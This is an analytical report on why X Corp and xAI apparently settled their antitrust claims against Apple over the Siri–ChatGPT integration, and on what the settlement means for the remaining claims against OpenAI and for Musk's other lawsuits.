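Neither the plaintiffs nor Apple is known to have publicly explained the settlement. The approaching trial is the best-supported reason, especially for Apple, because it fits the timing. The plaintiffs probably also wanted a simpler case against OpenAI. They may have received money or better treatment for Grok, but there is little evidence of either. A link to SpaceX's mobile phone business is even more speculative, and pressure from SpaceX's investors is the least likely reason.

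Several of these reasons could be true at once. Most of the evidence is about timing, and two events happening close together doesn't show that one caused the other.

Press coverage gives little explanation for the settlement. Pavlo Doroshenko joked in *Ілон Маск передумав судитися з Apple*, on the Ukrainian technology site Gagadget, that a war on two fronts was too draining even for Musk, but he added that neither side had explained the decision. OpenAI questioned the motive for settling, according to a machine-written DoNews item that doesn't include what motive OpenAI suspected. The other explanations below are inferences from what the companies were doing at the time, because nobody involved in the talks has described the negotiations.

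### The approaching trial

The plaintiffs moved to drop Apple about six weeks after the discovery deadline and, if the October trial date still stood, five weeks before the trial could have begun. Companies often settle at this point because each side has seen most of the other's documents, so they are more likely to agree on what the claims are worth, and neither has yet paid for a trial. If Pittman had already postponed the trial, the timing is less significant, but the end of discovery would still have been a natural time for talks.

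A large antitrust trial can cost each side tens of millions of dollars, but that would not have worried Apple much. Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a $50 million trial would have cost it roughly four hours' profit. Losing was a much bigger risk, because the plaintiffs claimed billions and the court would have tripled any damages.

A loss could also have hurt Apple in other cases. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has allowed judges to hold a defendant to a finding from an earlier case it lost, even if a different plaintiff is now suing. Consumers suing Apple in New Jersey over its alleged smartphone monopoly could have tried to rely on a finding in Fort Worth that Apple had monopoly power, although the judge could have refused if this would have been unfair to Apple. Apple's settlement offers to the Justice Department earlier in 2026 suggest that it was already trying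 to avoid such a finding.

Apple also had reason to worry about its documents. In 2021 Epic Games' lawsuit over the App Store revealed an old email in which Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, was concerned that offering iMessage on Android would make it easier for iPhone families to give their children Android phones. Three years later the Justice Department quoted the email in its own suit against Apple. Magistrate Judge Ray's order to search Federighi's files for the Fort Worth case could have produced more emails like it.

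The settlement reduced this risk because the plaintiffs now have much less reason to show a jury what Apple's managers wrote about keeping customers on the iPhone. Some risk remains because Apple's employees and documents still matter to the claims against OpenAI.

The approaching trial explains less about why the plaintiffs settled, because they still have to prepare for a trial against OpenAI, whose lawyers can question Musk and his executives about xAI's disappearing messages. To avoid a trial, the plaintiffs would have needed to settle with OpenAI too. They may have tried and failed, but settlement talks are usually private, so the public might not know about an attempt.

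### A simpler case against OpenAI

The claims against Apple had become harder to prove, and dropping them lets the plaintiffs spend their time on OpenAI.

By June 2026 the plaintiffs had failed to obtain some of the evidence they wanted on super apps and iPhone sales. To win the smartphone claims, they would have had to explain to a jury why people keep buying iPhones and how a super app might change that. Federal judges often limit the hours each side has at trial, so arguing about smartphones could have left less time for chatbots.

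Any settlement with Apple alone would have left the claims against OpenAI in place, so their survival doesn't show that the plaintiffs settled in order to concentrate on them. The plaintiffs' choice to settle with Apple rather than OpenAI is slightly better evidence of that motive. They had more to gain from good relations with Apple, because X and Grok both depend on the App Store to reach iPhone owners, while ChatGPT competes directly with Grok.

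In May a jury had also rejected a separate claim by Musk against OpenAI, as Constantin noted. That defeat may have made him more determined to win in Fort Worth, or made his lawyers more cautious about taking a complicated case to a jury. Either would be a reason to simplify the case, but caution would also have been a reason to settle with OpenAI.

The main weakness of this explanation is how much the plaintiffs gave up. They lost the chance to collect damages from Apple and to obtain a court order against the only company that can put Grok into Siri. They might have accepted this for nothing if they thought their claims against Apple were nearly worthless, but they would have wanted something in return if they thought the claims had a reasonable chance of succeeding. The size of any payment would be the best evidence of what they thought, but the companies have kept it secret.

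Apple has since had its own legal dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images (exact copies of the storage) of 14 employees' devices. The judge had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (AppleInsider, 2026). OpenAI's promise does not admit that it has the secrets, although AppleInsider's headline suggests that it does.

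If Apple's relationship with OpenAI had already broken down by September, Apple had less reason to stay in the Fort Worth case alongside it. But both companies still had an interest in showing that their agreement was lawful, and the breakdown would not explain why the plaintiffs wanted to settle.

### Better treatment for Grok or X

Apple could have offered the plaintiffs some of what they had sued for, such as a place for Grok in Siri, faster reviews of its updates or more recommendations in the App Store. This would explain why the plaintiffs gave up their claims permanently. Apple had told the court that it intended to add other chatbots, so promising to include Grok might have been a small concession for Apple but could have been worth far more to xAI.

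A change on Apple's devices would be the best public evidence of such a promise, but it is unclear whether Apple has treated Grok or X any differently since 14 September. Apple released iOS 27 that same week (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), but it would have finished most of that version well before the plaintiffs filed their motion. The features in iOS 27 are therefore weak evidence about the settlement, and later updates would be better evidence.

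Apple may have promised something even if nothing has changed yet. Apple took six months to release the ChatGPT integration after announcing it in June 2024. If Apple agreed in September 2026 to add Grok to Siri, the same schedule would put the release in March 2027.

Some changes would also be much better evidence than others.

| Possible change | How soon Apple could make it | Other likely explanations |
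|---|---|---|
| Grok joins Siri together with several other chatbots | Months | Apple had planned to add more chatbots anyway |
| Grok joins Siri well before Claude or Gemini | Months | xAI was ready first |
| Grok or X joins the "Must-Have" list | Days | Apple's editors made an ordinary change |
| Apple reviews Grok's updates faster | Days | The updates were simpler |

The second would be the strongest evidence. The hidden code in iOS 27 referred to Claude, so Apple would need a reason to let Grok in first. The last would be almost impossible for outsiders to detect unless xAI published its review times.

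Pittman found that the settlement was irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, which makes it less likely that Apple promised to let Grok into Siri. Letting Grok in would affect both the injunction and the damages that the plaintiffs want from OpenAI. A judge could still call such a promise irrelevant, for instance because it concerns Apple's future plans and the claims concern a 2024 agreement.

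An example with invented numbers shows how much the ruling might matter. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance beforehand that the settlement promised Grok a place in Siri. Suppose also that Pittman would have found a settlement with that promise irrelevant 30 percent of the time, and one without it 80 percent of the time. After his ruling, the chance of a promise falls to about 14 percent:

(0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.14

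The ruling is weaker evidence that Apple made no promise about the App Store. The plaintiffs did allege that the partnership with OpenAI gave Apple an incentive to push ChatGPT up the App Store rankings, according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition*. But a promise to review Grok's updates within a certain time would have almost no bearing on whether OpenAI had broken the law, so Pittman could easily have found it irrelevant.

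The ruling contains almost nothing about payment or why the companies settled, and the settlement agreement might not explain their reasons either. Whatever their real reasons, companies usually write in such agreements that they want to avoid the cost and uncertainty of further litigation and that neither side admits fault.

The public evidence therefore cannot distinguish a large payment from a small one, or from an agreement in which each side simply walked away.

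### Starlink and the iPhone

SpaceX, which owns both plaintiffs, needs Apple's cooperation for its phone service, Starlink Mobile. On 8 October, 24 days after the motion to drop Apple, Levytam (2026) reported in *SpaceX Strikes Deal to Acquire Nationwide Spectrum for Starlink Mobile* that SpaceX had agreed to acquire rights to radio frequencies around 800 MHz across the United States. Signals at these frequencies pass through walls better than higher-frequency signals, so they should improve indoor reception. SpaceX plans to combine satellites with ground-based coverage and become a "major mobile carrier in the US", according to Christoffel (2026) in *SpaceX to become ‘major mobile carrier’ in US with Starlink Mobile upgrades*.

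A carrier with that ambition would struggle without the iPhone. A phone can use a frequency only if its radio hardware and software support it, and Apple controls both on the iPhone. SpaceX probably spent months negotiating for the spectrum, so its managers could well have had these plans in mind when the plaintiffs settled.

But the lawsuit had not stopped iPhones from using Starlink. When the plaintiffs sued in August 2025, T-Mobile customers could already send texts from their iPhones through SpaceX's satellites. Large companies often do business while suing each other, as Apple did when it bought screens and chips from Samsung throughout their seven-year patent fight. SpaceX may have wanted better relations with Apple, but it did not obviously need to end the lawsuit to sell phone service to iPhone owners.

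SpaceX and Apple have also disagreed about satellites. The Information reported in 2025 that in 2022 Musk offered Apple 18 months of exclusive satellite service for the iPhone for $5 billion up front, and that Apple refused. Apple worked with Globalstar, a smaller satellite company, and in November 2024 agreed to invest up to $1.5 billion more in it, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple to invest up to $1.5 billion more in Globalstar* (2024).

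Four days before the plaintiffs filed their motion, Apple gave owners of eligible older iPhones another year of free satellite access (Pandey, 2026, *Apple again extends free iPhone satellite access by one year*). The timing is probably a coincidence, because Apple had made similar extensions before and giving its own customers a free service doesn't benefit SpaceX.

SpaceX may even compete with Apple in hardware. In July, *SpaceX developing AI hardware product that's 'slimmer than an iPhone,' reports WSJ* (Hall, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was working on an AI device. The technology analyst Gene Munster expects SpaceX to make a phone eventually, although Musk has repeatedly said he does not want to (MacDailyNews, *Gene Munster*, 2026). Munster's prediction does not explain the settlement. If he is right, SpaceX will need Apple less in the long run, but it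 will still want iPhone owners as customers until its own phone has sold well.

If the settlement was part of a wider agreement with SpaceX, Apple might adapt new iPhones to Starlink Mobile's frequencies or sell the service in its shops. Neither would be strong evidence of such an agreement, since Apple supports other carriers' networks too and a new national carrier would expect the same. Terms that Apple gave only to Starlink would be better evidence. Pittman's ruling doesn't show whether there was a wider agreement.

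### SpaceX's investors

Companies about to sell shares often settle lawsuits, partly because they must describe the important ones to investors. SpaceX settled a different case while preparing its public offering, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency*. The company had sued the California Coastal Commission over a vote against more rocket launches from a base in Santa Barbara County, calling the vote "naked political discrimination".

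That case resembles the one against Apple in that a Musk company, SpaceX, was the plaintiff, the judge had let at least parts of the suit go forward, and the two sides filed their terms under seal. It shows that Musk's companies are sometimes willing to settle lawsuits they started, even after an early win.

But the timing doesn't fit the Apple settlement well, because SpaceX sold its shares in June, three months earlier. Investors also have less to fear from a lawsuit their company brought than from one against it, since losing this case would cost SpaceX mainly legal fees. And if SpaceX had wanted to reassure shareholders by ending litigation, it would have had much the same reason to end the case against OpenAI.

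SpaceX is now a listed company and must report income large enough to matter to investors, which might still help show whether Apple paid to settle. But Bloomberg Government said SpaceX's valuation could top $2 trillion, and a company that large might not have to list even a few hundred million dollars from Apple separately.

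## What does Apple's departure change in the claims against OpenAI?

Two of the complaint's ten claims ended when Apple left the case, and the other eight continue against OpenAI alone. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear them in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. If OpenAI loses, it will owe nearly all of the damages by itself. The plaintiffs can no longer win a court order putting Grok into Siri, but they still need to prove nearly the same things about chatbots.

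The table follows the original complaint, which the plaintiffs had probably not amended by September.

| Claims | Allegation | Original defendants | Position since 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | Apple and OpenAI | Continues against OpenAI |
| 2 and 3 | Monopolization and attempted monopolization of smartphones | Apple | Ended |
| 4 and 5 | Monopolization and attempted monopolization of generative AI chatbots | OpenAI | Continue |
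| 6 to 10 | Further joint claims, including conspiracy to monopolize and breach of Texas antitrust law | Apple and OpenAI | Continue against OpenAI |

The alleged conspiracy covered both smartphones and chatbots, according to CTV News, so the smartphone market has not dropped out of the case entirely.

### Suing one side of an agreement

A plaintiff who accuses several companies of conspiring can choose which of them to sue. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1945, when Georgia accused a group of railroads of fixing freight rates. It applied the same rule in 1990 to a patient who had sued the maker of a spinal implant in federal court without including the surgeon or the hospital. Without this rule, a plaintiff could be blocked from suing any of the conspirators because one was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

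Releasing Apple does not automatically release OpenAI either. Under an old common-law rule, a plaintiff who released one wrongdoer released them all, but in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to antitrust cases. A release now frees only the companies that the parties meant to free. However, companies often release each other's affiliates, customers and business partners in one long list. If X Corp and xAI signed such a list without excluding OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that it was released too. Their lawyers are unlikely to have made that mistake while keeping the case against OpenAI alive. Judge Pittman also found that the settlement was not relevant, and he would have had an obvious reason to find otherwise if he had seen such wording.

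OpenAI can't treat the dismissal as proof that Apple did nothing wrong. In the film-poster case, the Supreme Court noted that the judge had made no findings when the first suit ended in 1943, so the dismissal settled no facts. The Fort Worth jury can therefore find that OpenAI conspired with Apple without returning a verdict against Apple.

The plaintiffs still have to prove Apple's part in the alleged conspiracy, and how much they must prove about it depends on the claim. Under Section 1, they can easily prove an agreement, since both companies announced it. If they attack only its known terms, Apple's motives matter little, because a contract can harm competition even if no one intended it to. But Apple and OpenAI both say those terms let Apple add other chatbots. The plaintiffs may therefore need to prove an unwritten understanding that Apple would keep Grok out, which requires evidence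 of what Apple promised. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has required evidence that tends to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently.

Conspiracy to monopolize is harder to prove because it requires specific intent to monopolize. Apple had little reason to want OpenAI to have a monopoly in chatbots. A company that relies on an outside supplier usually prefers several to compete for its business, so that it can bargain with them or switch between them.

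The plaintiffs' account of Apple's motives doesn't help much here. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), they say Apple was "blindsided by major innovations in AI" and turned to OpenAI in desperation. A company in that position has an innocent reason to choose the best-known chatbot. The plaintiffs could plausibly reply that such a company also has little bargaining power, so Apple may have accepted exclusivity because OpenAI insisted on it. A reluctant agreement still counts under Section 1, but it is poor evidence that Apple wanted OpenAI to dominate.

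Apple's departure affects the fourth and fifth claims least, because they concern OpenAI's own conduct and do not require a conspirator. But if Apple rejected Grok entirely for its own reasons, OpenAI did not shut Grok out of Siri. Apple's reasons therefore matter to every claim that depends on Siri, and the plaintiffs must now prove them without Apple as a defendant.

### What remains of the smartphone theory?

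X Corp and xAI can still argue that OpenAI helped Apple protect its power over smartphones. A company can join a conspiracy to monopolize a market in which it sells nothing. But they would have to convince the jury that OpenAI wanted Apple to dominate smartphones, which looks like the weakest part of their remaining case.

OpenAI reaches many of its users through phones. A dominant phone maker could charge it for access or replace ChatGPT with its own assistant, and Apple has already moved in that direction with the new Siri app. OpenAI also wants to sell its own devices. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*), alleging that some former Apple employees helped OpenAI take Apple's secrets and develop consumer devices faster (Law360, *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*).

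A company that plans to sell hardware has little reason to protect the iPhone. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI made its hardware plans after it signed the integration agreement, which might work if the dates support it. They could also answer that OpenAI did not care what happened to smartphones as long as it got Siri's requests, but that would not establish an intent to monopolize smartphones.

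X Corp and xAI would also need to prove Apple's market share, the difficulty of leaving the iPhone and the threat from super apps. Before the settlement, proving these could have helped them win damages from Apple. Now it would add little to what they can collect, because they can already seek damages for Grok's lost users under the chatbot claims. A sensible plaintiff would probably keep the smartphone theory only to explain why Apple might have rejected Grok, since proving a motive takes much less evidence than proving a monopoly.

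X Corp has lost more of its case than xAI has. Its main complaints were about Apple's App Store and its hopes of building a super app, which Apple had allegedly obstructed. A conspirator can be liable for what its partners do to carry out a shared plan, so the plaintiffs could try to hold OpenAI responsible for slow app reviews or poor App Store search rankings. They would have to show that Apple did these things as part of a plan with OpenAI. If Apple acted alone, the claims over that conduct ended with the settlement.

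X Corp may also have trouble showing that it can sue over chatbots. The Fifth Circuit requires both an antitrust injury and a proper plaintiff, which usually means a customer or competitor in the affected market. xAI is a competitor, but X Corp only offers Grok to its users, so any harm to it is less direct. Losing X Corp as a plaintiff would not weaken the case much, because xAI has the main claim for Grok's lost users.

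### Who pays if OpenAI loses?

Antitrust conspirators have joint and several liability, so a plaintiff can collect all its damages from any one of them. The rule protects plaintiffs when one conspirator has no money or has left the case. If OpenAI and Apple broke the law together, OpenAI owes the full amount, minus what Apple has already paid, even if OpenAI persuades the jury that Apple was 90 percent responsible.

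OpenAI also could not make Apple pay part of any damages afterwards. In Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law gives a defendant no right to such payments, known as contribution. A construction company had sued Texas Industries, a concrete supplier, for fixing prices in the New Orleans area, and Texas Industries tried to make the other suppliers that had allegedly taken part pay some of any damages.

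Contribution seems fairer, because without it a plaintiff can settle cheaply with one conspirator and leave another to pay for everyone. But a company might also be less willing to join a conspiracy if it could have to pay all the damages. The Court left the choice to Congress, which has never created a general right to contribution in antitrust cases.

OpenAI can still expect credit for any money that Apple paid for the same loss. Suppose the jury finds that the agreement cost xAI $1 billion, and that Apple paid $200 million to settle. Both numbers are invented. OpenAI's bill depends on whether the court subtracts the settlement before or after it triples the loss:

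- After trebling: (3 × $1 billion) − $200 million = $2.8 billion
- Before trebling: 3 × ($1 billion − $200 million) = $2.4 billion

Courts subtract the settlement after trebling the damages. A federal appeals court in California did so in 1957, and the Fifth Circuit took the same approach in Sciambra v. Graham News in 1988. OpenAI would therefore owe $2.8 billion. Subtracting before trebling would save the remaining defendant three dollars for every dollar that another defendant had paid, which would make plaintiffs much less willing to settle with one defendant at a time. The two results always differ by twice the settlement, or $400 million here.

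If Apple had stayed in the case, lost alongside OpenAI, and agreed to split the damages equally, each company would have paid $1.5 billion. OpenAI now risks almost twice that. Apple didn't have to agree to an equal split, but OpenAI has now lost that possibility. If the plaintiffs won, OpenAI would also owe their reasonable lawyers' fees.

The credit may be smaller than the settlement, because Apple was also settling claims that did not involve OpenAI, such as the monopolization claim over smartphones, and may have obtained a release from other disputes. If the court decided that half of the $200 million was for those other claims and disputes, OpenAI's bill would rise to $2.9 billion. If Apple paid nothing, OpenAI would owe the full $3 billion. The credit would be harder to calculate if the settlement consisted of business terms, such as better treatment for Grok, because someone would have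 to estimate their dollar value.

The court has to know what Apple paid before it can take the deduction, so OpenAI would have a much better argument for learning the amount after a verdict than it had in September.

Defendants sometimes agree in advance how they will divide a judgment. These agreements typically require a defendant that settles early to persuade the plaintiff to reduce its claim against the others. It is unclear whether Apple and OpenAI made one. If they did, the plaintiffs may already have promised Apple to collect less from OpenAI.

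OpenAI could save more by disputing what caused the plaintiffs' losses. It has to pay only for harm caused by its own violations or a joint violation, so the plaintiffs' experts must separate the effects of the integration agreement from those of Apple's independent decisions and ordinary competition. MCI, a telephone company, won $1.8 billion in an antitrust case against AT&T, but an appeals court threw out the award in 1983, partly because MCI's study did not separate losses caused by unlawful conduct from losses with lawful causes. A second jury's award came to about $113 million after trebling.

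In the example above, suppose that $300 million of the $1 billion came from App Store decisions that Apple made alone. OpenAI's bill would fall from $2.8 billion to $1.9 billion, even with the same $200 million credit:

(3 × $700 million) − $200 million = $1.9 billion

Before the settlement, this argument would have shifted part of the damages to Apple. Now the plaintiffs would recover nothing for that part beyond what Apple has already paid them. Their experts therefore have a stronger incentive to attribute as much of the loss as they can to the integration agreement, and OpenAI's experts have the opposite incentive.

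### What could the court still order?

The plaintiffs want an injunction as well as money, and they gave up much of the possible injunction by settling with Apple. Pittman can no longer order Apple to add Grok, speed up its reviews or change its recommendations.

The judge could still order OpenAI to stop doing things that keep competitors out. For example, he could bar it from enforcing an exclusivity clause, offering Apple better terms for refusing other chatbots, or punishing Apple for adding one. The government's case against Google is a useful precedent. In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app. Apple was not a defendant, although it was Google's most important distributor. The order made it easier for Apple to use Google's competitors without requiring it to choose any of them.

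An order like that would be worth much less to xAI if Apple is telling the truth about the integration agreement, because it would give Apple a freedom that Apple says it already has. The order would matter only if OpenAI has been holding Apple back, through the contract or in some other way.

An injunction can sometimes bind a company that is not a party to the case. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it applies to the defendant, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in active concert or participation" with them. If Pittman banned exclusivity and Apple then secretly agreed with OpenAI to keep Grok out, he could hold Apple in contempt as well.

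An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Apple merely because the two companies have a contract. The Supreme Court said in 1945 that an injunction cannot bind people who act independently and whose rights the court has not decided. In 1969 it overturned the part of an antitrust injunction that covered the defendant's parent company, because the parent had not been a party and had never had a hearing on whether it was acting in concert with its subsidiary. If Apple decided on its own to keep Grok out of Siri, an injunction against OpenAI would not stop it.

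The plaintiffs could ask for a more drastic remedy, such as an order forbidding OpenAI to supply ChatGPT through Siri. That would end the integration, because the extension depends on OpenAI's servers, but it would take a feature away from iPhone owners without giving them another chatbot. Pittman could soften the order by letting OpenAI continue as long as Apple admitted competitors, which would put indirect pressure on Apple. OpenAI would object, with some justification, that he was penalising it for a decision only Apple can make.

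Apple and OpenAI both have rights under the integration agreement, and courts usually want every party to a contract to be present before they cancel it. Now that the plaintiffs have settled with Apple, a ban on particular terms or conduct by OpenAI is more realistic than an order ending the whole agreement.

### Apple's documents and witnesses

Both sides can still use the documents Apple handed over in discovery, within any limits the court has set on confidential material, but some of those documents may now be harder to show to a jury.

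The difficulty comes from the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside the courtroom when a party offers them as proof that they are true. The rule exempts a defendant's own statements, including many of its employees' emails, when the plaintiff uses them against that defendant. A hypothetical email from an Apple manager to a colleague might read, "We can't add Grok because OpenAI would object." If Apple were still on trial, the jury would probably see the email, though Pittman might tell the jurors to consider it only against Apple. Because OpenAI did not write it, this exemption would not allow the plaintiffs to use it against OpenAI.

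The plaintiffs have other ways to get such an email before the jury. A conspirator's statement can be used as evidence against its partners if the judge finds it more likely than not that they were conspiring, and that the statement was made during the conspiracy and helped to advance it. The judge may consider the email itself when deciding this, but needs other evidence too. A request that an engineer stop work on Grok might advance a conspiracy, but a complaint over lunch about OpenAI's demands probably wouldn't.

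Formal documents are easier to admit as evidence. The integration agreement is admissible because of its legal effect, whether or not anything in it is true, and the hearsay rule has a separate exception for records that a company keeps as a regular part of its business. Candid emails are the most vulnerable to exclusion, and they are also the most likely to contain evidence of an unwritten understanding. OpenAI has a milder version of the same problem if it wants to use Apple's emails about plans to add more chatbots.

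Getting live testimony from Apple's employees is another problem. Rule 45 generally lets a court summon a witness to trial only within 100 miles of where the person lives, works or regularly does business in person. Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, is well over 1,000 miles from Fort Worth. Apple also has a large office in Austin. That is more than 100 miles away, but the court can summon an ordinary witness from anywhere in Texas if the trip would not cost that person much. However, the Apple employees who negotiated with OpenAI probably work in California.

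The same limit applied while Apple was a defendant. But a company that faces billions of dollars in damages usually has its executives testify at trial in its defense, and its opponent can then question them before the jury. Apple no longer has that reason to send anyone. The plaintiffs may have to rely on recorded depositions, which a court can accept from witnesses more than 100 miles away. Courts disagree about whether they can force a distant witness to testify live by video.

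Nobody can ask a recorded witness new questions at trial, although either side may have found something important in the documents after the witness testified. Some witnesses may not have been recorded at all. For example, Apple had asked the court to protect Tim Cook from being deposed, and it is unclear whether he ever testified. If he didn't, the jury will probably not hear from him.

Apple's employees may have mixed feelings about OpenAI. The two companies were still acting jointly in the case in May, but Apple sued OpenAI two months later. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, Gary Bornstein of Cravath, also leads Epic Games' App Store case against Apple, according to 凤凰网.

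Even so, Apple's witnesses will probably support OpenAI on the most important question, which is whether Apple promised to keep other chatbots out of the iPhone. Apple still faces lawsuits from the Justice Department and consumers in New Jersey, so it would be foolish to admit to such a promise in Texas. An Apple employee who did admit it would be unusually believable, because the admission would harm Apple.

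Rule 408 limits what either side can tell the jury about the settlement. In Kennon v. Slipstreamer (1986), the trial judge told the jury that the absent defendants had settled for $10 each. The Fifth Circuit accepted that a judge may sometimes mention a settlement so that jurors don't wonder where the other defendants went, but held that it was wrong to reveal the amount. Jurors in Fort Worth may therefore learn that Apple settled, but they are unlikely to hear what it paid.

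The rule does not restrict evidence of Apple's own lawsuit against OpenAI in the same way, because that lawsuit is not a settlement. If an Apple witness harmed OpenAI's defence, OpenAI could ask Pittman to let the jury hear about the trade-secrets dispute as a possible source of bias. He could still refuse if he thought it would distract from the case.

### Does the settlement help or hurt the plaintiffs?

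OpenAI can make a good case that the suit is weaker. The plaintiffs say that Apple shut Grok out, but they have permanently dropped their claims against Apple, which controlled access. They can no longer get an order that would let Grok in, and they must prove Apple's reasons with recordings and contested emails. OpenAI can also blame Apple for the exclusion without Apple's lawyers there to respond. If the jury believed that Apple had made the decision alone, OpenAI would have a complete defence to the claims about Siri.

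The plaintiffs can reply that they never needed Apple as a defendant to prove that OpenAI harmed competition in chatbots. They can now present the jury with a simpler case about one company and one market. Apple's lawyers will not be at trial to defend the integration, and its engineers may not testify about why adding a second chatbot took so long. OpenAI also has more reason to settle, because if it lost, it would owe almost the entire judgment and could not recover any of it from Apple.

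The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on damages, and OpenAI has the stronger one on the injunction. The settlement probably makes it slightly harder for the plaintiffs to prove that OpenAI broke the law, mainly because Apple's internal emails and executives would be easier to put before the jury if Apple were still a defendant. This effect is likely to be small compared with the existing weaknesses in their case, especially the doubtful evidence that the agreement was exclusive and the inflated estimate of how many prompts it closed off.

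Whether the plaintiffs made a good bargain depends on what Apple gave them. In the earlier example, suppose they had a 20 percent chance of winning $3 billion before the settlement, so that their claim was worth $600 million on average. They then took $200 million from Apple and kept a claim for $2.8 billion against OpenAI. They come out ahead if their chance of winning that claim is still above about 14 percent:

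($600 million − $200 million) ÷ $2.8 billion = 0.14

A payment of that size could therefore make up for X Corp and xAI losing some of their evidence. If Apple gave them nothing of value, any fall in their chance of beating OpenAI would leave them worse off, unless their savings on legal fees made up for it. This calculation also leaves out the injunction, which may have been worth more to xAI than the damages if it would have put Grok into Siri.

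## Where does the case against OpenAI stand, and how does it fit with Musk's other suits?

The claims against OpenAI are due to go to trial in March 2027, if the date in the Chinese report based on Reuters is right. The last known ruling in the case came on 17 September 2026, when Judge Pittman refused to show OpenAI the settlement.

OpenAI has won two other cases in California, one brought by Musk and one by xAI. Those results don't decide the antitrust case, because neither court ruled on the integration agreement. OpenAI says the lawsuits are a campaign of harassment, but Musk's motives have little bearing on whether OpenAI broke antitrust law.

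### Waiting for trial in Fort Worth

A March 2027 trial would mean the case was not tried on the October docket. It is unclear when or why Pittman moved the trial, so the delay is not evidence that Apple's departure disrupted the case.

The later trial date gives OpenAI more time to seek summary judgment. It would have about 30 weeks between the end of discovery and the start of March, compared with 11 before an October trial. It is unclear whether OpenAI has filed a motion. There is no sign that the plaintiffs have settled with OpenAI or that either side has appealed.

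The case may still be moving forward, because much of the work between discovery and trial, such as exchanging expert reports, gets no press coverage.

The table lists the case with the related lawsuits. Apple's trade-secret suit against OpenAI is easy to confuse with xAI's trade-secret suit, but it is not one of Musk's.

| Lawsuit | Who sued | Main allegation | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
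| Antitrust, Fort Worth | X Corp and xAI | The integration agreement shut out other chatbots | Trial due in March 2027 |
| OpenAI's mission, Oakland | Musk | OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose | Jury found for OpenAI in May 2026; Musk said he would appeal |
| Trade secrets, San Francisco | xAI | OpenAI obtained secrets through former xAI employees | Judge dismissed the suit with prejudice in June 2026 |
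| Trade secrets, California | Apple | OpenAI obtained secrets through former Apple employees | Trial set for 19 July 2027 |

Apple's suit also names two former employees and io Products, OpenAI's hardware business, as defendants (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*). If both trial dates hold, Apple employees may testify about OpenAI in Fort Worth four months before Apple's own trial against OpenAI.

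### The suit over OpenAI's mission

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024 he sued it and Microsoft, its largest investor, in federal court in California. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission as a public charity by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate as a for-profit business, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury in January 2026.

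According to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), the suit was worth $150 billion. Weeks before the trial, Musk changed what he was asking for, which OpenAI called a "legal ambush" (*OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The nine jurors rejected all of Musk's claims after less than two hours, according to a commentary from Fudan University. They decided on 18 May that he had sued too late, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026). California law gave him three years to sue, according to *Elon Musk breaks silence on OpenAI trial decision*, a short news summary on Allmind.

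Such a time limit usually starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, so a three-year limit was a problem for any claim he could have discovered before August 2021. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Microsoft's much larger investment in 2023 fell within the limit, but the verdict implies the jurors thought Musk had known enough before then.

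The jury found that the claim was filed too late, so it did not need to decide whether the claim was true. The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI kept to its mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The status of the appeal is unclear. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when, so he would have a better chance if he could show that the judge misstated the law to the jurors or kept important evidence from them.

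Part of the lawsuit may remain undecided. xAI joined Musk as a plaintiff in November 2024, and one of the antitrust claims was that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its competitors. The judge put antitrust issues on hold when she set the trial schedule in 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. Bloomberg Government's analysis says that antitrust "appears nowhere in the complaint", which seems to be true only of the claims the jury heard. It is unclear what has happened to the antitrust claims since the verdict.

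### The trade-secrets suit

xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2025, a month after the antitrust suit began. It said that OpenAI had hired its employees to get hold of its secrets. Much of the case concerned Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time on 15 June 2026. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She also said xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company is not liable merely for hiring an engineer who took files from an old job, though the engineer may well be.

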